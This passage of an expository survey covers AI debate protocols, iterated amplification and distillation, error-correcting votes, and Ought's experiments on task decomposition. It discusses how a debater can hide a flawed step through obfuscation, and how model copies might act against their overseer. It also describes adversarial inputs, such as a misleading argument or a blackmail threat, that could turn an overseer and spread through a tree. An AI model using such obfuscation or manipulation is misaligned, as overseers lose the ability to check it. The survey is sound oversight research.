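Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which A writes out the whole computation and B points to one faulty step, so nobody has to summarise a state. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how much of such a debate the judge must read. For a circuit of a million logic gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 for the address of the gate that B disputes, one for the output A claimed for it, and two for its inputs. This count grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size because the length of an address does. A still has to write out a million values, and the result assumes that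 both debaters have unlimited computing power.

This depends on B being able to find the mistake. The 2023 protocols guarantee that by requiring A to write out its reasoning in a form that people could check in full, given enough patience. Without that requirement, A can hide a mistake from everyone, including itself. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, discuss an example from earlier work by Beth Barnes. A claims that a very large number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so at least one of the assertions must be false. To find out which, B would have to factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time for numbers this large.

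Their remedy is to let B give a probability that each part is true. A then chooses a part where it thinks B's estimate is wrong, and if neither can find the flaw, B wins. However, an honest A can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts have small effects on the conclusion. The protocol should take less work than writing everything out when the number of parts in each split is much larger than the factor by which errors can grow.

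If a computation is split into two halves and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the whole can have a 2% chance of being wrong. The error can double this way at every level of decomposition. A conclusion that rests on a large majority of scientific studies is much less vulnerable to individual errors, because a few bad studies won't overturn it.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) finds a similar limit with one model and no opponent. It cites a proof that no general method can work, because if the result depends on every human judgment, the checker has to check them all. But if the result would survive a small fraction of wrong judgments, spot checks are enough. If at least 1% of the judgments would have to be wrong to change the result, then 300 random checks of a wrong result have a 95% chance of finding a wrong judgment, whether the computation used ten thousand judgments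 or ten million. The full protocols also have to stop the model from changing its account once it knows which judgments will be checked.

### When the extra cost stays small

Keeping the overhead low therefore requires both a shallow tree and a number of subquestions per split that stays roughly constant as tasks grow. The table shows the trade-off for a task of 1,024 steps, using the single-run formula and one call for each part.

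| Parts per split | Levels | Overhead if each answer is used 10 times | Overhead if each answer is used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.07 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.13 | 2.33 |
| 32 | 2 | 2.07 | 11.67 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 35.13 | 342.33 |

Splitting a task into fewer parts takes fewer calls per training answer, but four parts may be better than two if each level takes a long time to learn. In the bottom row, H does the whole task by asking about every step, so there is nothing left to amplify. Asking several copies the same question and taking a vote multiplies the number of calls in the same way. The number of parts matters even more in debate with probabilities. In the 2025 protocol, B's work includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where q is the number of parts, which is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten.

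Each subquestion must also be easier than its parent by a constant fraction. A question that takes 1,024 steps to answer needs ten levels of decomposition if each subquestion is half as hard as its parent, but 66 if each is 90% as hard. Subquestions could easily be that hard. For example, answering "What are the biggest risks of this design?" may take almost as much thought as deciding whether to build it.

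Overlap between parts is less of a problem. If H needs three half-sized parts instead of two, the full tree has 59,049 single steps at the bottom instead of 1,024. Distillation avoids nearly all of that increase, because each training answer needs only one more call and there are still ten levels.

Combining the answers must also take little work. For the permutation it takes at most one lookup. In another of the 2018 tasks, finding the sum of up to 64 values, H splits the values into two groups and adds the two totals. Combining answers is harder when sorting a list. Two sorted lists of half a million names are easy to describe, but merging them can take almost a million comparisons, far more than H could make for one training answer, so H would have to split the merging into subquestions too. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable model could take over some of H's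 work, such as choosing a useful subquestion, but that adds calls.

Finally, the training questions have to include the subquestions, in sensible proportions. For the permutation task, Christiano and colleagues first chose one of five ranges for the exponent, from 2–3 up to 32–63, and then an exponent within that range, so each level of halving got a fifth of the questions. If they had drawn exponents evenly from 2 to 63, about half of the questions would have come from the top range and only 3% from the bottom range, which the model has to learn first. On a real task, the designer would have to find a good mix without knowing in advance what H will ask.

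## Keeping errors from multiplying

A cheap decomposition can still produce a worse model than ordinary training, because every extra answer is another chance to go wrong. Suppose H splits a question into 64 small ones and needs all 64 answers to be right, and each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake is

$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47$$

A model that is 99% accurate on the small questions therefore fails on almost half of the big ones. A baseline that answered the big questions directly with 60% accuracy would beat it.

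If the errors are not independent, the bounds in *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) put the failure rate between 1% and 64%. It is 1% if the errors always occur together and 64% if no two ever do.

*Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an AI agent's chance of finishing a task as a similar product, with one factor for each subgoal the designer sets. The agent runs out of steps if the subgoals are too big, and has to keep stopping at points that don't suit the way it works if they are too small. On Terminal-Bench v2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, agents did better when the designer specified only the first few subgoals and left the rest open. A baseline trained on outcome reward has that freedom throughout the task.

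### Voting on each answer

The obvious remedy is to ask several copies each small question and take the majority answer. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two are:

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

The chance of a mistake somewhere among the 64 answers falls from 47% to about 2%, for three times as many calls.

For T answers that are each wrong with probability e, the whole fails with probability at most Te. To keep total failure below δ, each answer's error must therefore be no more than δ/T, so doubling the task halves the error that H can accept. If each copy is right with probability p, above one half, a standard bound that Aksu uses puts the error of an n-way vote at no more than $e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$. Setting this equal to δ/T gives

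$$n = \frac{\ln(T/\delta)}{2(p - 1/2)^2}$$

The number of copies needed per answer grows only with the logarithm of T. When each copy is wrong 1% of the time, three copies per answer keep the total chance of failure near 1% for 32 answers, five do so for 1,024, seven for 32,768 and nine for 1,048,576. The formula overestimates how many are needed, giving 17 copies for the 64-answer example, where three are enough. Less accurate copies are needed in far greater numbers. If each is right only 60% of the time, the formula gives 404 copies for the same task, and every doubling of T adds about 35.

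In the single training run described earlier, voting, if it works, adds modest overhead because H needs votes only on the few subquestions behind each training answer. With two subquestions and each answer used ten times, three copies per subquestion raise the overhead from 1.07 to 1.2, and nine copies raise it to 1.6.

Voting among copies works if they err independently and the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If 40% of copies give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, the right answer will win a large enough vote even without a majority. But if 40% give the right answer and 60% all give the same wrong one, a vote among three copies is wrong 65% of the time, and adding voters raises the error rate.

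### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that a system using voting can complete a task of over a million steps without error when these conditions hold. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models tested earlier usually managed five or six disks, and with more disks their success rate fell to zero.

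In MAKER, each call to the model makes one move. The prompt contains the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the prompt for the next step. At every step the system samples answers until one is k votes ahead of all the others. If a copy is right with probability p and every mistake is the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the chance of completing all s steps is

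$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

For a million steps and a 1% error rate, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of four gives 99%. The lead needed, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. The expected number of calls is about sk/(2p − 1), where p is the chance that a single vote is correct, so the number of calls grows in proportion to s log s. Votes on the same step can run in parallel, but the steps have to run in order.

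Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and a lead of three. The run took at least three million calls and contained no errors. Giving each call more steps would have been far more expensive, because two copies then have to agree on the whole sequence. At a 1% error rate per step, only about one attempt in 23,000 gets all 1,000 steps right. By their formula, splitting the task into 1,000-step pieces would cost more than 10,000 times as much as splitting it into single steps.

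The system also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format. The error rate was on the order of one in a thousand for short answers but rose to about 10% once an answer passed roughly 700 tokens. Discarding these answers mattered most for steps where copies tended to fail together. When the program tried to repair badly formatted answers instead, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than independent errors would explain. Even in the successful run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

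The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The designers supplied the strategy, each step had exactly one right answer, and a short list of disks described the whole position. Voters could therefore agree word for word, and the designers could measure the error rate on sample steps before paying for the full run. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, the company behind the work, describes it as executing a known plan. In a smaller test, copies of the model also proposed and voted on ways to split up multiplication problems. With enough votes, they solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

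MAKER is good evidence that voting can control random errors over a very long computation, but weak evidence that decomposition can beat ordinary training, because a model with access to a computer could write a short program that solves the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, but wanted to test whether a model could carry out a long series of steps.

### Reliability amplification

Two good plans for a tram network may not share a sentence, so H can't just count matching answers. Christiano took up this problem in 2016, though he worried more about copies acting against the overseer's interests than about wrong facts. The arithmetic is the same for both. If ten decisions each have a 1% chance of being disastrous and one disaster spoils the result, the result is bad almost 10% of the time. He used the term "reliability amplification" for turning a system that usually behaves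 well into one that does so much more often.

He proposed taking three copies, letting them talk, and having each suggest an action. Each copy then approves or rejects every suggestion, and the group picks at random from those with the most approvals. Let ε be the chance that a copy is bad. Two or more are bad with probability about 3ε², and then the group fails. Exactly one is bad with probability about 3ε. If the group picked at random from all three suggestions, it would choose the bad copy's a third of the time, which would bring the failure rate back to about ε. The improvement therefore depends entirely on the good copies' ability to recognise a good suggestion. With ε at 1%, the failure rate is about 1% if they can't, 0.3% if the group picks a single bad copy's suggestion one time in ten, and 0.03% if it never does.

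In an example from Christiano, each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one, the bad answer looks like any other, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Long tasks are harder because a copy may suggest the first step of a plan that only it knows how to finish, so the group has to agree on the plan as well as the step. Discussion also takes time that each copy could have spent on the problem, so the group gains reliability but loses some ability.

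This loss has to be smaller than what amplification gains. Suppose a round of amplification raises ability by Δ′ and multiplies the error rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification lowers ability by Δ and divides the error rate by R. Repeating them in the right proportion makes progress on both if

$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}$$

For example, if each round of amplification makes errors ten times as common and a reliability round makes them a hundred times rarer, one reliability round offsets the errors added by two rounds of amplification. The reliability round can then reduce ability by up to twice what one round of amplification adds. Christiano thought the condition was plausible but far from certain.

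He considered the problem less serious for approval-based training. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and the overseer gives an arbitrary rating 1% of the time, the average reward for an action changes by at most 0.01. A model trained on those ratings should still avoid actions that normally score very badly, whereas a model trained by imitation could learn to reproduce the bad 1%.

Christiano limits the idea to failures that happen by chance. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines many copies of himself working together, each of which has a destructive urge on one day in a million. A large group will rarely contain two such copies on the same day. But a particular situation might trigger the same failure in every copy, and then a larger group is no safer.

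### When every copy makes the same mistake

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple model of this. With probability q, a shared failure affects all the voters and each errs at rate r. Otherwise, they err independently at rate p. The table applies the model to the 64 answers, with r set to 1 so that a shared failure makes every copy wrong. A single copy is wrong 1% of the time in every row.

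| Errors that all copies share | Failure with one copy | With three copies | With unlimited copies | With unlimited copies and 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| One in ten | 47% | 8% | 6% | 64% |
| Half | 47% | 28% | 27% | 99% |

Even if only a tenth of the errors are shared, a large task will probably fail however many copies vote. Aksu points out that adding copies to the vote fails to correct a shared cause of error only if that cause makes each copy more likely to be wrong than right. A large vote still gives the right answer if the cause raises each copy's error rate to 40%, but at 80% a three-way vote is wrong 90% of the time.

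Language models often repeat their mistakes. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models voted on behalf of people, and Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of those people. Using five runs instead of one did not represent the worst-served group any better. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compared single answers about legal documents with votes over three answers to the same request. Voting changed the accuracy of four models by less than half a percentage point in either direction.

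Using different models gives limited protection against errors because the models often make the same ones. When models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a rough conversion from actual votes to effective ones. If errors on any two attempts have an average correlation of ρ, then N attempts are worth about

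$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. Eight attempts at a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6, and no number of attempts can count as more than 3.3. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand attempts count as about ten. Its experiments also gave each voter a different reasoning strategy, in the hope of making the errors less alike, but the idea failed.

Solving the problem again by a different method is more promising. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open models 150 competition mathematics problems and took a majority vote over 16 answers to each. They then generated eight more answers and replaced the majority answer only if enough of the new ones agreed on an alternative. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed anything. When the model wrote programs instead, replacing the majority answer only if at least six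 of the eight programs gave the same new answer corrected 2.6 mistakes per 100 cases and introduced none. However, some of that gain may have come from more accurate arithmetic.

### Choosing among samples

H can also collect several attempts and choose the best instead of the most common. The right answer then needs to appear only once, but H has to recognise it. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. One attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks. When it made eight attempts per task, at least one was correct on 79.0%. A selector that used a model to criticise and compare the attempts chose a correct one on 76.4%, without seeing the tests used for scoring.

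In 89% of the remaining failures, none of the eight attempts was correct. Allowing 16 attempts raised the ceiling only from 79.0% to 79.2%. A judge cannot choose a correct answer if the model never produces one. Ma and Zhang found the same obstacle in mathematics. When the majority answer was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 attempts only 43% of the time.

In other cases the right answer is among the attempts, but the judge can't identify it. When another model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the attempts, a judge comparing a correct patch with an incorrect one did only 4 percentage points better than chance. Letting it read the project's code raised this to 9 points and increased its share of the possible gain from 24% to 40%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues use a bound under which getting one such comparison right 99% of the time would take about 1,440 independent votes with the smaller advantage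 and 285 with the larger. If a judge tends to prefer wrong answers, repeating its comparisons makes the wrong choice more certain.

### How errors pass from round to round

Distillation can remove some errors without any extra calls. Suppose a tenth of the training answers are wrong, but the mistakes are scattered at random. Nothing about a question then predicts which wrong answer will accompany it, so the right answer remains the model's best guess. Choosing the most likely answer works like a vote across all the similar questions in the training data. (If the model instead samples its answers in the proportions it learned, it will still be wrong a tenth of the time.)

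A mistake with a pattern survives this averaging because the model can learn the pattern. For example, if the amplified system counts everyone who changes trams as two passengers, its ridership forecasts are too high for every network with an interchange, and the distilled model learns to overestimate ridership on those networks. In the next round, H asks several copies about each district. Their answers agree, and H adds the inflated figures into a forecast for the city. Comparing that forecast with ticket sales might expose the mistake, but asking more copies won't.

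Learning also adds errors. Suppose every question splits into two, and at each level distillation makes the model wrong on a further 0.5% of questions. Without voting, the model is wrong 27% of the time after five levels and almost always after ten. If H could take a three-way vote on each subquestion, with independent errors, the error rate would stay near 0.5% at any depth. But voting isn't enough if distillation adds too many errors. If it adds 10% at each level, more than 90% of answers are wrong after six levels, even with voting.

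Those favourable figures assume that the copies make errors independently, but they are copies of a single network. If the network has learned a wrong answer to a subquestion, all the copies are likely to give it, so taking three votes is little more reliable than asking once. H would have to find the answer another way, for example by splitting the question differently or running a program, and each extra method adds to the work of producing the training answer.

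## Checking that a task can be decomposed

A tree of people may be unable to do a job even if nobody in it makes a mistake. In the limit, a model trained by imitative amplification copies HCH, an unbounded tree of this kind, so it can't design a good tram network unless HCH can. Hubinger therefore argues that performance competitiveness depends on whether HCH is universal enough to solve the hard problems people want advanced AI for.

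### Splitting what one person cannot solve

Hubinger's condition is that a person who can't solve a task can always break it into easier ones. It only has to hold for the people whose work supplies the training data, and the developer can choose and train them.

The overseer must be able to keep splitting subquestions until somebody can answer them. A single subquestion that nobody can answer or split blocks every question that depends on it. Each split must also produce easier questions. Replacing "What should the city build?" with "Which design would serve the city best?" only rewords the question.

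The condition fails if hard problems require flashes of insight, which Hubinger worried no tree of people could reproduce. For example, a mathematician may suddenly see that a problem about knots is really about algebra, without being able to list the questions that led there.

A tree of people can carry out any procedure it is given, including any computer program, but that doesn't help much because it may not be able to find the right procedure. Ought (2018), a nonprofit that tested whether people can solve problems in small, separate pieces, built software that records how a person answers a question and reuses the steps. After its engineer had worked through two short expressions in a simple programming language, the software could evaluate every other expression in that language by itself.

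Christiano has suggested that the HCH tree could search for a solution where nobody can build up to one, using its other members to judge the candidates. Suppose the missing idea fits into 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are then 10⁴⁰⁰ candidates, and repeated halving narrows them to one in only about 1,330 levels. But a question near the top of the tree, such as "What is the best idea that begins with the word 'suppose'?", takes nearly as much insight as the original. A distilled model could learn the answers only if they followed some pattern that it could pick up without doing the search. HCH might therefore reach the insight even though no practical training run would. A search that large may also turn up a text that the judges wrongly accept.

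### Inventing Hessian-free optimisation

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged Christiano to explain how a tree of short-lived helpers could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a mathematical method for training neural networks.

Most training methods use the slope of the network's error, which is how the error changes as each parameter moves. Curvature, or how the slope itself changes, can show which way to move much more precisely. But the full table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Hessian-free optimisation uses the curvature without writing out the table. If f is the error, θ the parameters and v a small step, then

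$$\nabla^2 f(\theta)\,v \approx \nabla f(\theta + v) - \nabla f(\theta)$$

The left side is the Hessian multiplied by the step. The right side needs only two lists of slopes, which are cheap to compute.

In the challenge, each helper lives for one day, because a developer couldn't collect enough training examples if each example took a person a month. The helpers start out knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening. Hessian-free optimisation needs calculus, which they don't have time to learn. A teacher can explain curvature to a beginner by comparing it to acceleration, but Yudkowsky saw no everyday comparison that would let a beginner design something with the Hessian-free method. Even if one existed, he thought someone who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

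The helpers could still succeed by passing symbols around according to rules, so that together they ran an intelligent program, but Yudkowsky ruled this out. He compared it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following a rule book. The helpers would understand the program no better than that person understands Chinese. Their good intentions would offer no protection, because they couldn't tell whether the new method was serving a good purpose or a bad one. The tree would either lack the ability or have it in a form that none of the helpers could supervise.

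Christiano answered that any knowledge people can write down formally can be spread across many short-lived helpers. He thinks intuition reaches quickly what formal steps would reach slowly, and that distillation is meant to speed up those steps. A small example supports him. The function x² + xy has slopes 2x + y and x. At the point (3, 1) they are 7 and 3, and at (4, 3) they are 11 and 4. The differences, 4 and 1, are exactly the result of multiplying the Hessian by the step (1, 2). Someone who knows only arithmetic can calculate them from the two slope formulas.

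But that person is using a method somebody else invented, and Yudkowsky had asked how the tree would invent it. Christiano also granted that formal work leaves a safety problem, since helpers who manipulate a theory step by step may not see whether it only makes predictions or also pursues some goal. He thought that harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and hoped to combine weak helpers in ways that added ability without adding those kinds. His case for safety didn't assume that a system of good parts must be good. He wanted to settle the remaining questions by experiment, on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

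The calculus example is out of date, because a language model in 2026 has read many calculus textbooks before amplification begins. The challenge now applies to ideas that no textbook contains. An experimenter could pick a method published after the model's training text ends and test whether copies of the model that each see only a small piece of the problem reinvent it as often as one copy that works on the whole problem for a long time.

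### When a little help is enough

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues required only that the answers to subquestions help a little, not that the task be completely decomposed. For example, an overseer who couldn't reduce Hessian-free optimisation to arithmetic might still have a slightly better idea after hearing colleagues' partial thoughts.

Whether slight help is enough depends on what happens in later rounds. If every round improves the model by 10%, on some scale where improvements multiply, fifty rounds make it 117 times as good. If the first round adds 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. The first round is the same in both cases, so one successful round is poor evidence that later rounds will add much.

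Distillation loses part of the gain from each round of amplification. If the distilled model keeps 95% of the amplified system's ability, a 10% gain shrinks to 4.5%, which still multiplies ability by about nine over fifty rounds. If the model keeps only 90%, it gets 1% worse each round, even though the subanswers helped every time.

Yudkowsky described how progress could stop altogether. In his example, a network chooses better Go moves the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to immediately choose the moves the first would choose after 100 steps, runs the second network for longer, and repeats the process. If the original network would eventually have stopped improving, the later networks stop at the same point, because the training includes no outside signal about which moves win games. Christiano agreed that amplification can't beat letting a person think for as long as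 they like, but he didn't consider this a strong objection because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them had little time.

In Go, that ceiling would be a serious disadvantage, because a baseline that learns from wins and losses can keep improving past the level of the best human player. The baseline has no comparable signal to learn from when the task is a transit plan.

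An average gain can also hide a lack of progress on some kinds of question. Suppose help from the copies improves answers about cost by 20% but doesn't improve answers about how passengers will behave. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the average gain is 10%, but every plan that depends on passengers' behaviour still relies on answers that haven't improved. The developer needs to track the difference in performance between the amplified system and a single copy over several rounds, separately for each kind of question.

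### How much each overseer may see

Yudkowsky's helpers were short of time, and the developer may also want to restrict what they read. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can look at as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only short messages from a limited set, and passes longer material on to other copies without looking at it.

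The restriction is for security. Some inputs, perhaps a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might turn an overseer against the task. That overseer could copy the text into its answer, and the next reader could pass it further up the tree. Small inputs leave less room for an attack and let the developer check how the overseer responds. According to Saunders, Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. In ordinary English, these sets correspond to inputs of roughly 10 and 38 words.

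Saunders points out that if the set of inputs is finite, the developer could record the person's response to each one and replace the person with the resulting table. With 10⁸ inputs and a minute for each, that would take about 830 working years, which a large company could pay for. With 10³⁰ inputs, it would be impossible. Anyone who doubts that a lookup table working with many copies of itself could do a task should therefore doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

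The restriction removes much of what makes people useful. A person can recognise a cat at a glance, but a low-bandwidth overseer never sees the whole picture. Christiano tried a game in which two debaters argued about an image in front of a judge. One might claim that it showed a cat because the ears were pointed, then that two lines met at 60 degrees at the edge of an ear, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge could look at. After three rounds, he believed that the honest debater could win quite easily and that amplification could classify images by following such arguments in reverse. Three informal rounds are weak evidence, and the honest debater could see the cat before having to justify the answer, whereas an amplified system working up from pixels would first have to find the ears.

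Saunders concludes that people first have to work out explicit rules for a task, and that a model trained this way learns those rules and no longer learns to reason from people. He became more nervous about the approach once he understood that Christiano meant the low-bandwidth version. Hubinger thought the method needs a high-bandwidth overseer and was sceptical that a low-bandwidth one could do much.

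The difficulty remains even with high bandwidth. Saunders asks whether a person could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook in 15 minutes by delegating to people who don't know the subject and have 15 minutes each. By the middle of such a book, students have usually built up the necessary concepts over weeks of easier exercises. The people in the tree would have to write those concepts down in a form that a newcomer could use within minutes.

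Here too, evidence about safety and performance should come from the same kind of overseer. If the high-bandwidth version fails on a task, the low-bandwidth version will fail too, so it makes sense to try the easier, high-bandwidth version first.

### Ideas that no overseer would have had

Approval-based amplification can avoid some of these limits, since H only has to recognise a good idea. For example, a planning team might never think of running trams along a disused freight line, but everyone on the team would see the merit of it once they had the map and the costs. Hubinger expects approval to outperform imitation if people are much better at recognising good ideas than at producing them.

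Training pushes the model toward whatever H rates highly, which is dangerous when H makes mistakes. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is better than anything the tree would have produced, and H gives it top marks. Another ten in 10,000 are bad in ways H can't detect, and H gives them top marks too. H is right about 99.9% of all proposals. But if the model learns to produce only top-rated proposals, in the proportions in which they occur, ten out of eleven will be bad. A model trained to imitate people would rarely produce either kind, because the people it copies rarely do.

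H can improve these odds by asking subquestions. If asking the copies about costs, safety and past failures exposes 99% of the bad proposals that H alone would have accepted, ten out of eleven top-rated proposals are good, up from one in eleven. The advantage of approval over imitation therefore depends on how well H can break the checking into subquestions.

Imitation can also involve a search for approval. An overseer who is stuck might ask the copies for a thousand proposals, have other copies rate them, and return the highest-rated one. A model that imitates this process gains both the power and the risk of approval-based training. The developer can forbid such searches, but Saunders worried that imitation might be unable to solve many problems without them.

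### Ought's experiments with people

Ought tested decomposition on people before language models could do the work. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Its software, Mosaic, showed one question or subquestion at a time to each participant, who usually had 90 seconds to answer it or split it further. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one or two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. Ought also found that the time limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limits on how much they could read and write.

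A second experiment, Relay, did not prescribe a method. Each participant worked for ten minutes on a programming puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems, and then left notes for the next person. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. One participant later recalled that reading the puzzle and the notes sometimes took the whole ten minutes. The best rounds had a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. According to another, second-hand account, someone would eventually ignore the notes and solve the puzzle alone in a single turn.

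Four out of 40 is weak evidence against decomposition. The puzzles got an average of seven attempts, or 70 minutes of work, and some participants couldn't have solved them even with unlimited time. Ought also had no comparison group of individuals working alone. It called both experiments exploratory and said that decomposition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking people to split up tasks and began asking them to split up the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that breaking down any interesting task had required extremely large trees of subtasks. If experts or trained models could already produce good answers, it made more sense to use them and decompose only the checking. Checking is often easier than producing an answer, just as it is easier to check a finished Sudoku than to solve one. When a model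 can't copy a demonstration exactly, evaluation also provides a measure of which of its attempts are better.

In the new design, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly and the other tried to make a false answer convincing, though neither could invent quotations. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each one became a new contest with a new judge. If every judge asked all six, three levels would contain 258 subquestions. In practice, one tree of contests had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and was still unfinished after more than two months. Ought then had the experts agree on a single branch to follow. Ought hadn't got the method to work reliably, and found that participants' strategies tended to suit the rules of the game more than evaluation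 in general.

Ought (2020) got the most informative results from a simpler experiment. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote claims about them, some true and some false. They supported each claim with quotations, or with smaller claims backed by quotations, and another expert added quotations against the claim. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step did. Ought analysed 49 such arguments, using 2,722 judgments.

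Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the two-level arguments and the most favourable settings, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Its accuracy was 69%, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and accuracy was 59% and 55% under two other settings it reports. The experiment also couldn't show whether two levels were better than one.

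The mistakes are more useful than the scores for checking whether a task can be decomposed. In one review, the quotations called some activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the false claim that they were at high school. The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the clues to their age were scattered through the text, and no short quotation could correct the impression. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. One reviewer conveyed that a film was good by describing several scenes, but no single sentence said so. In other cases the judges didn't notice that a piece of the argument was missing, and the opposing expert couldn't point this out by quoting the review.

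Decomposition may be easier for copies of a model than for these participants, because the copies have the same skills and aims and can all learn the same way of working together. Sceptics answer that companies divide intellectual work badly even though most of their employees are also trying to help. One engineer recalled hardware projects in which the best solution to a problem with a laser was a different algorithm, which only someone who understood both would have found. Copies of a model would have the same problem, despite their shared training, if each saw only the laser or only the algorithm.

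Ought had always planned to automate its participants' work. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, and Byun and Stuhlmüller of Ought say it could do many tasks without special training. By the end of that year, Ought was adding features based on GPT-3 to Elicit, its research assistant. In 2022 Ought called itself an applied AI lab and said that Elicit's design relied on supervising a system's reasoning and not only its results. The human experiments had shown how to test whether hard tasks can be decomposed, but they therefore ended without a clear answer.

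### A check before training

A developer can test a decomposition without building the whole tree. H splits a sample question, and experts answer the subquestions directly. If H can't produce a good answer with their help, the split has failed. If H can, a critic picks the subquestion that looks hardest to split. A new overseer who has seen nothing else then splits that subquestion, and the process repeats. With four subquestions at a time, following one branch through ten levels takes 40 expert answers, whereas the full tree has more than a million questions at the bottom. The critic may miss the worst branch, so the developer should try several critics on several questions.

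Someone as skilled as the overseers should also attempt the original question with all the material and plenty of time. Otherwise, as in Relay, nobody can tell whether the decomposition or the difficulty of the question caused a failure.

Some signs are visible even earlier:

| What to look at | Likely to decompose | Unlikely to decompose |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a helper | A few sentences are enough | The helper has to read nearly everything |
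| Meaning of each part | Stays the same when read alone | Changes with the rest, as with irony |
| Form of the answer | H knows in advance what to do with it | H can't say what would be useful |
| Effect of one part on another | Small, or easy to state | A change in one means redoing the others |
| How people learn the skill | From instructions | From long practice that they can't explain |
| Several rounds of help | Each adds about as much as the last | The gains soon shrink towards nothing |

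Ought collected a question about how many cells there are in a very small species of frog, and it has nearly all the good signs for decomposition. H asks one helper for the volume of the frog and another for the volume of a cell, then divides the first by the second. Neither helper needs to know why H is asking. Judging whether a film review is sarcastic, on the other hand, has most of the bad signs.

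Many useful tasks have some parts that can be split up and others that must be considered together. A transit plan includes cost estimates that separate helpers can make, but a new interchange may change the best route for every line that passes through it. The human, H, could delegate the estimates and give one helper the whole map. That requires a high-bandwidth overseer and a copy of the model that can already handle the map as a single question.

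## Training the distilled model

Even when H can split a task well, the developer has to train one fast model on the results. That model's quality depends on what it learned before amplification began and on what it copies from the amplified system.

### Kokotajlo's dilemma

In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, Kokotajlo conjectured that the most capable AI systems would combine the best algorithms, training objectives and data, and that a system lacking any one of these would be much less competitive. He thought this left a developer who wants to use amplification with two options, both bad.

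If the developer trained a model inside the scheme from the start, the model would learn only from what the scheme supplies, such as people's answers to questions. It would miss the data and objectives that made competing models capable. Kokotajlo imagined a world in which general intelligence comes from huge networks that compete and cooperate in many video games. In that world, a model trained only to win debates before human judges would be far behind.

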